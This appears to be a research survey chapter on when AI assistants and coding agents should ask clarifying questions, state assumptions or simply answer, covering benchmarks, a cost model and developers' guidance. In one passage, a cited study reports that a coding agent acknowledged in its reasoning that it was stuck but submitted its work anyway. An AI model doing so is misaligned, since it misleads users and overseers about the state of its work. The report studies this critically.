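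Supervised tuning was more effective in *When to Ask, When to Answer* than it was for Li, Wu and Meng. It taught a model to ask the right number of questions in 89% of the cases that needed two. Reinforcement learning sometimes did worse. In one run, the model learned to answer after one question even when it needed two or three.

Most of these methods rely on simulated users who cooperate and know what they want. A real person may not know whether their company uses a calendar or a fiscal year, or may ignore the question.

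### Coding agents and missing requirements

Coding agents can look for a missing fact before they ask about it, and may not notice it is missing until they have started work. Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks to study this, half on software and half on database queries. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task and gave the agents a tool that answered questions about those facts. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts supplied and then when they had to ask.

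| Model | Database queries, all facts given | Database queries, had to ask | Software, all facts given | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The agents missed many of the gaps. GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of them in database tasks and 27% in software tasks. Claude resolved 61% of the database gaps, but it didn't always ask when it noticed a problem. In 45% of its failures in one category, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This newer model shows much the same pattern that Su and Cardie found.

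Missing facts would ruin ordinary work less often than these results suggest. The researchers chose facts that an agent couldn't guess, and counted a task as a success only if the agent resolved every gap. An unstated convention often has a default that suits many users, so an agent that never asks would do better on conventions than it did here.

The same study trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask. It gave 0.3 points for a question that targeted a missing fact, took away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and added a reward at the end for the share of gaps the model had found. The model became better at finding gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions. Training on database tasks also helped on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical omissions. The held-out tests had only 30 tasks of each kind.

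Coding agents can complete many more tasks when their questions are answered. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 100 paid software jobs into tasks with incomplete requests and told the agents to clarify the requirements before writing code. An AI client answered their questions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking.

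Some of the missing details were about how to start the program and format its output. An automatic test can reject otherwise good software that gets these wrong, which helps explain why so few attempts succeeded without questions. The gap between 49% and 75% is more informative about current agents, because it remained even though they were told to ask. An earlier test, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), likewise found that interaction improved results by up to 74%, but that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

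Without such instructions, models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examined 300 sessions of simulated office work, in which GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. Asking often therefore doesn't guarantee useful questions, though the comparison doesn't show that asking less is better, because the models differ in many other ways.

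*CONTRA* (2026) generates many possible questions and keeps only those whose answers would change the code, so the model doesn't decide entirely on its own what to ask. For a project with no licence, "MIT or GPL?" would pass this filter because the two answers lead to different files. With four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method balanced finding necessary questions with avoiding needless ones better than the other methods tested.

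In everyday use, Claude Code asks fairly often. In a study of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic reports in a blog post about the data that Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the low rates in Su and Cardie's test aren't inevitable for language models.

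Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, and some of those choices may have been about conventions. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the data don't show whether it stopped at the right moments or how many wrong assumptions it made without stopping.

### When the first assumption is wrong

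The case for answering first depends on the model recovering when the user corrects it. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models use information given later in a conversation. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including code and maths, into pieces. A simulated user gave the first piece, then at most one more per turn.

In one conversation, the user first asked how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later said that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes. A model could have asked for these numbers at the start. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models often filled in missing details themselves and proposed a full solution too early. They then relied too heavily on that first attempt when the user supplied the real details.

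The models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Their best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew considerably. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, and newer ones may recover better.

The experiment didn't involve conventions. A wrong date in a one-line answer is easy to replace, but the risk is greater when a model has built something on the assumption. If it writes a year's bookkeeping plan around 31 December and the user then mentions living in Leeds, it might change the year-end to 5 April but leave an American filing deadline further down the plan.

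Laban and Hayashi think that their results probably understate the problem in real conversations, because their simulated users could always supply every missing detail.

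## When to ask, state an assumption or simply answer

A clarifying question costs every user a little time, while a wrong assumption can cost a few users much more. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumed convention is right for the user, $L$ the loss from an error the user doesn't notice, and $c$ the cost of reading and answering a question. A silent assumption costs nothing when it is right and $L$ when it is wrong, so on average it costs $(1-p)L$. A question costs $c$ every time, provided that the user can answer it and the model then gives the right rule. Asking is therefore cheaper than a silent assumption when

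$$c<(1-p)L,\quad\text{or}\quad p<1-\frac{c}{L}$$

A stated assumption gives the user a chance to catch the error. If the user notices the mismatch with probability $d$, and correcting it costs $k$, the average cost is

$$(1-p)\bigl(dk+(1-d)L\bigr)$$

Suppose an unnoticed error is ten times as bad as a question ($L=10$, $c=1$), a correction is twice as bad as a question ($k=2$), and 80% of users notice a stated assumption that doesn't fit them ($d=0.8$). The term in the large brackets is then 3.6.

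| Chance that the assumption is right | Silent assumption | Stated assumption | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |

If the assumption has a 60% chance of being right, asking has the lowest expected loss. At 90%, stating the assumption has about a third of the expected loss of asking, and making it silently has the same expected loss as asking. The expected losses of asking and stating are equal at about 72%.

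With these numbers, stating an assumption is always better than making it silently, because a correction carries a smaller penalty than an unnoticed error. The formula leaves out the time it takes to read "Assuming you file in the United States". If that adds a penalty of 0.05, a silent assumption is better only when it is more than 99.2% likely to be right. The formula also leaves out the people who catch a silent error, for example because the answer mentions dollars, so the table slightly overstates the penalty for silent assumptions.

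The break-even points depend heavily on how much an error costs:

| Loss from an unnoticed error | Asking beats silence when $p$ is below | Asking beats stating when $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 62% |
| 10 | 90% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

If a user would hardly mind the wrong spelling of "organisation", a question would bother them more than the mistake, so asking is never worthwhile. Giving the wrong colours for the wires behind a light switch could kill someone, so a model should ask even when it is nearly certain which convention applies. A request for a crisis line is harder, because a wrong answer could also do serious harm, but a person in distress might give up instead of answering a question.

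The choice also depends on how likely users are to notice a wrong assumption. In the 60% case, stating the assumption becomes better than asking if more than about 94% of users would notice a mismatch. A sole trader in Leeds will probably notice "Assuming you file in the United States" at the start of an answer, but may miss it in a final paragraph of caveats. Someone who has just moved to Britain might read the same words without realising that the assumption makes the answer useless to them.

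### The probability for this user

The probability $p$ has to describe the person asking, which neither the training text nor the model's own output measures directly. In the earlier typicality bias example, post-training raised the share of 31 December from 60% to about 88.5%. A developer who used that figure for $p$ would calculate a cost of 0.41 for stating an assumption, well below the cost of asking. If only 30% of the app's users need the December date, the real cost is 2.52, and the model should have asked.

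A model can also be almost certain that the tax year ends on 31 December for American calendar-year filers, but completely uncertain whether the user is American. If asked how confident it is in "31 December", it could give a figure for either judgement or a mixture of the two.

A better starting point for $p$ is the mix of conventions among users who leave the country out, adjusted for clues such as a mention of rupees. Developers can estimate that mix from their own records, but outsiders usually can't, and neither can a model that receives only the prompt.

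### Estimating the value of a question

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that makes a more general version of this calculation before each reply. It uses value of information, decision theory's measure of how much a new fact would improve a decision on average.

In the tax example, suppose 60% of users need the American date, 30% the British and 10% the Indian. Answering "31 December" then has an average loss of 4. Asking "Which country do you pay tax in?" removes that loss but adds a loss of 1 for the question itself. Asking "Do you pay tax in India?" helps only the Indian users. The British users still get the wrong date, so the average loss from wrong answers falls only from 4 to 3, which just offsets the loss from asking. Asking a British user to choose between Leeds and London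 doesn't reduce the loss from wrong answers at all, since both cities have the same tax year.

The last question would still reduce uncertainty about where the user lives. Some earlier systems choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove, and can therefore pick questions whose answers change nothing. REVOIR instead works as follows on question answering:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean, and scores how well each fits the conversation.
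2. It drafts five clarifying questions and an answer.
3. For each question, it simulates the replies that users with different intentions would give, and estimates how good its answer would be after each reply.
4. It makes a similar estimate for answering immediately, including the benefit of any correction the user might send.
5. It subtracts the cost of the messages, and asks only if asking has the higher value.

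Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, typically 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Beyond that the penalty rises steadily, and at twice the limit it equals the value of a perfect answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version, the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer. In that version, with GPT-5.4-mini, two uncertainty-based methods were about as accurate as REVOIR, and one was slightly better, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

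In the other version, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR, running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, then asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method. This matches the cost rule for cases where corrections take little effort. Agents that only reasoned before replying did not adapt this way, and GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort. Longer reasoning evidently went into improving the answer rather than considering whether to ask.

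A second test, ADAPT, is closer to private conventions. An assistant carries out cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen for someone with unstated habits, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The researchers set the penalty for asking a question close to zero to match the earlier systems, so this result is weak evidence of how well REVOIR accounts for a user's time.

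REVOIR looks only one question ahead. The language model estimates the users' intentions, their replies and the quality of the answers, so if it starts by giving the American reading too much weight, that mistake will affect the rest of the calculation. The researchers have not yet tested REVOIR with real users.

### Sampling the model's own answers

A simpler way to estimate whether a question is ambiguous is to answer it several times and compare the results. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this called belief-augmented generation. The model produces ten answers, which go back into its prompt with instructions for interpreting them. If the answers agree, the model should reply directly. If they address different readings of the question, it should ask for clarification. If they contradict one another on the facts, it should decline to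 answer.

If ten answers to the tax question included "31 December in the US" and "5 April in the UK", that would be a reason to ask for the country. If the answers gave three different dates for the Indian tax year, that would suggest the model hasn't learned the rule.

Baan and colleagues tried this with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA. Without any help, the models asked or declined on only 3% of the questions. Using the best prompt for each model and a second round of sampling before the final answer raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points.

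Much of that gain came from models declining to answer, not from clarifying questions. The researchers scored only the questions a model answered, so accuracy rose whenever a model declined one it would have got wrong. This was the main source of improvement for the two Qwen3 models.

The method was also poor at finding the ambiguous questions. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the questions selected for clarification were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those answered directly. For Gemini, the share of clarified questions that were ambiguous rose to 77% when it received the instructions without the ten answers. Some models attributed their own mistakes to ambiguity that didn't exist. When the sampled answers named different actors for one film role, a model might ask which adaptation the user meant, although there was only one.

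The test also makes clarification look more valuable than it is for many real conventions. For each ambiguous question, the researchers chose one of the possible meanings at random, as if users were equally likely to mean any of them. In practice, 90% of the people who ask a question may mean the same thing by it, and the rule would then often favour answering.

Baan and colleagues acknowledge that the samples show what is probable under the model, not what is true. Sampling will also underestimate how many conventions exist if the model has lost variety in post-training. If the model gives 31 December 88.5% of the time, there is a 29% chance that all ten samples will give that date. Under this method, the model would then answer directly, even if the user were in Mumbai.

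They also found that asking for answers of a sentence or less hardly changed accuracy, but the models often dropped the phrases that showed how they had read the question, such as which sport's World Cup they meant. A developer who asks for short answers could unintentionally keep the model from stating its assumptions.

### Alternatives that the model can answer

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that the right response depends on which alternatives a particular model knows. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. A model that knows both should ask which film the user means, but one that knows only the 2016 film has no alternative to offer.

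Their system, CircleClar, tries to find every answer that a model can support. It repeatedly prompts the model to list all plausible answers, then to write a more specific question for each one. For 31 March, that might be "When does the tax year end in India?" The model answers the new question several times, and the system keeps 31 March only if the model reliably gives that answer. The assistant should decline to answer if no answers survive, give the answer if one survives, and ask for clarification if several do.

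This check mostly removes invented answers, but it also removes a few good ones. On 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, CircleClar scored 46 out of 100 with Qwen3-30B, on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect answers. Asking the model once for a list scored 25. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 49 and 47, so CircleClar helped very little. Strong models can apparently list the alternatives they know when asked.

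CircleClar also chose between asking, answering and declining better than most of the other methods, including belief-augmented generation. The researchers judged these choices by how many answers each model could support, which CircleClar is also meant to count. This tests the choices fairly by the researchers' own definition, but it doesn't test whether a user would have wanted a question.

Under this definition, CircleClar ignores readings that a model can identify but not answer, as Tang and colleagues recognise. This is a problem for unstated conventions. Suppose a model can state that Bhutan has its own tax rules but not when its tax year ends. CircleClar would discard the Bhutanese reading, although a Bhutanese user needs to know that the American date doesn't apply. A stated assumption is then more useful than a bare answer, even if the model can give only one date.

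CircleClar also treats every surviving answer equally, so a rule used by a few thousand people counts as much as one used by a billion. This means $p$ can't be calculated from the number of answers. A developer can use CircleClar to choose which options to put in a question or a list, but would have to get the weights from user records and clues in the conversation.

### What users can and can't answer

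A model has more reason to ask when errors are serious and users are unlikely to notice them. Both are often true of legal questions, as the wrong-country answers described earlier show. Someone who doesn't know that the tax year varies between countries has no reason to check for an American assumption. Asking "Which country do you pay tax in?" gets the missing fact and shows the user that the answer depends on it, so they may also check which country other sources apply to.

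The main argument for answering first is that a reasonable guess is enough for most questions. Someone who wants a recipe, a short script or a rough idea of how unemployment insurance works may need nothing more. An answer also gives people something to react to, which can be easier than specifying what they want in advance.

Clarifying questions are especially hard for people who don't know the legal terms. An accountant can easily answer "Are you a calendar-year or fiscal-year filer?", but someone filing for the first time may have come to the chatbot because they don't know what such terms mean, and could guess, give up or pick whichever option sounds more official.

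The cost rule can account for users who can't answer the question. Let $u$ be their share, and suppose the model falls back on a stated assumption for them. Asking then costs $c$ plus $u$ times the cost of stating an assumption. In the 60% example, that is $1+1.44u$, which is less than 1.44 only if $u$ is below about 31%. If a third of users couldn't answer, it would be better to state an assumption from the start.

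This is a stronger argument against badly worded questions than against questions in general. The model usually knows the legal categories, so it can ask about facts the user knows and work out the category itself:

| Question that requires the legal term | Question about something the user knows |
|---|---|
| Where are you tax resident? | Which country do you live in, and did you move there this year? |
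| Are you an employee or an independent contractor? | Who decides your hours, and can you send someone else to do the work? |
| Do you want a copyleft licence? | May companies use your code in products whose source they keep secret? |

Even a clear question from a chatbot may call for information that the user would rather not disclose. A migrant worker, for example, may not want to say which country they work in or how long they have been there. If the chatbot instead lists the possible answers or states its assumption, the worker can find the relevant rule, or see that it is missing, without revealing anything.

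For an agent that takes actions, the best time to ask may come after it has started work. If a coding agent adds an MIT licence to a private project, deleting the file takes seconds. Once the developer has published the code and other people have copied it, the mistake can be very hard to undo. The agent could choose a licence provisionally, say so, and ask for confirmation just before publication. It would need to ask earlier if much of the work depended on the choice, because models have recovered poorly from early wrong assumptions in tests.

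### Developers' published guidance

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, an assistant that can't tell what a user wants should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" where possible. It should state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". When it is acting on the user's behalf and the user's goals are unclear, it should be more cautious and try to avoid bad effects that can't be reversed.

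This broadly agrees with the cost rule, though it gives no numbers. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a trip to London. The assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and waits for approval before it books anything. The user can correct any of these assumptions in a single reply, instead of answering separate questions about flights, budget and hotel.

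OpenAI also gives a reason not to ask too often. If an assistant requests confirmation for trivial actions, users may get into the habit of approving everything. An extra question therefore takes time and also makes users less likely to read later questions that may matter more.

Another part of the Spec, which is harder to apply to conventions, tells the assistant to generally assume that a user has goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and to avoid unnecessary or trivial questions. This works for preferences that most people share, such as wanting a recipe to taste good, but it doesn't help a model choose a tax year, because tax years differ between countries and no country's is the average one. A model that assumes a reasonable person would expect American practice could follow this advice and still make the wrong assumption for most of its users.

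An example about units comes closer to requiring stated assumptions. A developer tells the assistant to use only metric units, and the user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In a good reply, the assistant explains that it can't use miles and gives the distance in kilometres. The Spec counts giving kilometres without comment as misleading. The user named a unit here, so the example doesn't settle what to do when nobody has named one, but the reason for the rule still seems to apply if the assistant's choice would surprise the user.

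The advice to state assumptions doesn't appear to have a high priority. It was only a guideline in the February 2025 version, according to thezvi's list of rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that context alone can override guidelines, whereas only explicit instructions can override rules about truthfulness. A developer's request for one-line answers might therefore lead a model to leave out its assumptions, much as brevity did in Baan and colleagues' test.

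OpenAI revised the Spec again on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions some small edits, as well as changes concerning teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's capabilities, but does not mention any concerning ambiguous requests.

Anthropic's stated approach puts more emphasis on asking, at least for agents. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI instead wants the assistant to start with a guess and use its judgement about whether to ask questions. These statements are a weak guide to what the models do. In the simulated office work described earlier, GPT-5.2 asked questions in more than twice as many sessions as Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its current models, and accepts that they don't yet follow it fully.

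### Reading the location from settings

An application could avoid many questions by giving the model the user's country, which it might take from the account, the phone's region setting or the internet connection. OpenAI points out that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation and has to rely on what it can observe in the conversation. Adding the country takes little effort, and when The Verge tested chatbots on crisis lines, the two that used location data gave a user in London the right numbers immediately.

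Suppose the country in the settings is right for 95% of tax questions. With the penalties used earlier, the average penalty is 0.5 for a silent assumption, 0.18 for a stated one and 1 for a question. Location data would make most questions about the country unnecessary, but it wouldn't justify leaving the assumption unstated. "Your country is set to Britain, so your tax year ends on 5 April" takes a second to read. It also shows the user that the assistant has this information, which makes the country common ground between them.

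The remaining 5% are disproportionately travellers, migrants and people who live near a border or work for a foreign employer. If the settings are right only half the time for recent migrants, stating an assumption has a penalty of 1.8 for them, and asking is better. An assistant that is accurate for 95% of users overall can therefore serve one group badly, one that already has more trouble spotting rules from the wrong country.

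Part of the difficulty is that different questions depend on different places:

| Question | What determines the answer |
|---|---|
| Which number do I call for an ambulance? | Where the user is now |
| When does my tax year end? | Where the user owes tax, which can be more than one country |
| Do I need a visa for Japan? | The user's nationality |
| How much notice must my employer give me? | Usually where the user works |
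| Should I finish the food on my plate? | The host's customs |

A British tourist in Tokyo needs the Japanese ambulance number and the British tax deadline. The phone's current location gives the right country for the ambulance but not for the tax return, which needs the account's home country instead. An American who lives in Leeds may have to file in both countries, so even an accurate location isn't enough to determine which tax deadlines apply.

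Sources of location data also fail in different ways. A virtual private network, which many companies require for remote work, can make a connection appear to come from another country. An account may still list the country where its owner opened it. The phone's language is even weaker evidence, for the same reasons that the language of a prompt is a poor guide to jurisdiction.

An assistant can combine these sources. If the account, connection and language all indicate Britain, and the prompt mentions pounds, the assistant can state the assumption and answer. If the account is Indian, the connection is German and the user has just mentioned a new job, the assistant should ask.

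Sharing a location also reduces privacy, especially when the location is precise. The country is enough for most tax dates, and a state or province is enough for many other laws. Almost no question about conventions requires a street address. Precise location is useful for finding a nearby hospital, but an application can request it for that purpose and then discard it.

An assistant may pass on data from the user's phone. If it searches the web for "tax deadline Leeds", the search provider also learns something about the user. The Model Spec says an assistant should minimise side effects, including requests that send sensitive personal data to outside tools, and should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy. Searching for "tax deadline UK" would give the same answer and reveal less.

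A location in the prompt could also affect answers that have nothing to do with place. A model's probabilities depend on everything in its context, so a line saying that the user is in India might change a book recommendation or the tone of career advice. Developers can test for this by asking the same questions with different countries in the context and checking whether the answers change when they shouldn't.

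Keeping the location out of the prompt until a question requires it could limit this effect. The model could use a tool to request the user's home country for a tax question, or their current position when they need an ambulance, and the tool would show the user what it had shared. This relies on the model recognising that the answer depends on a place, which it must also recognise in order to ask the user.
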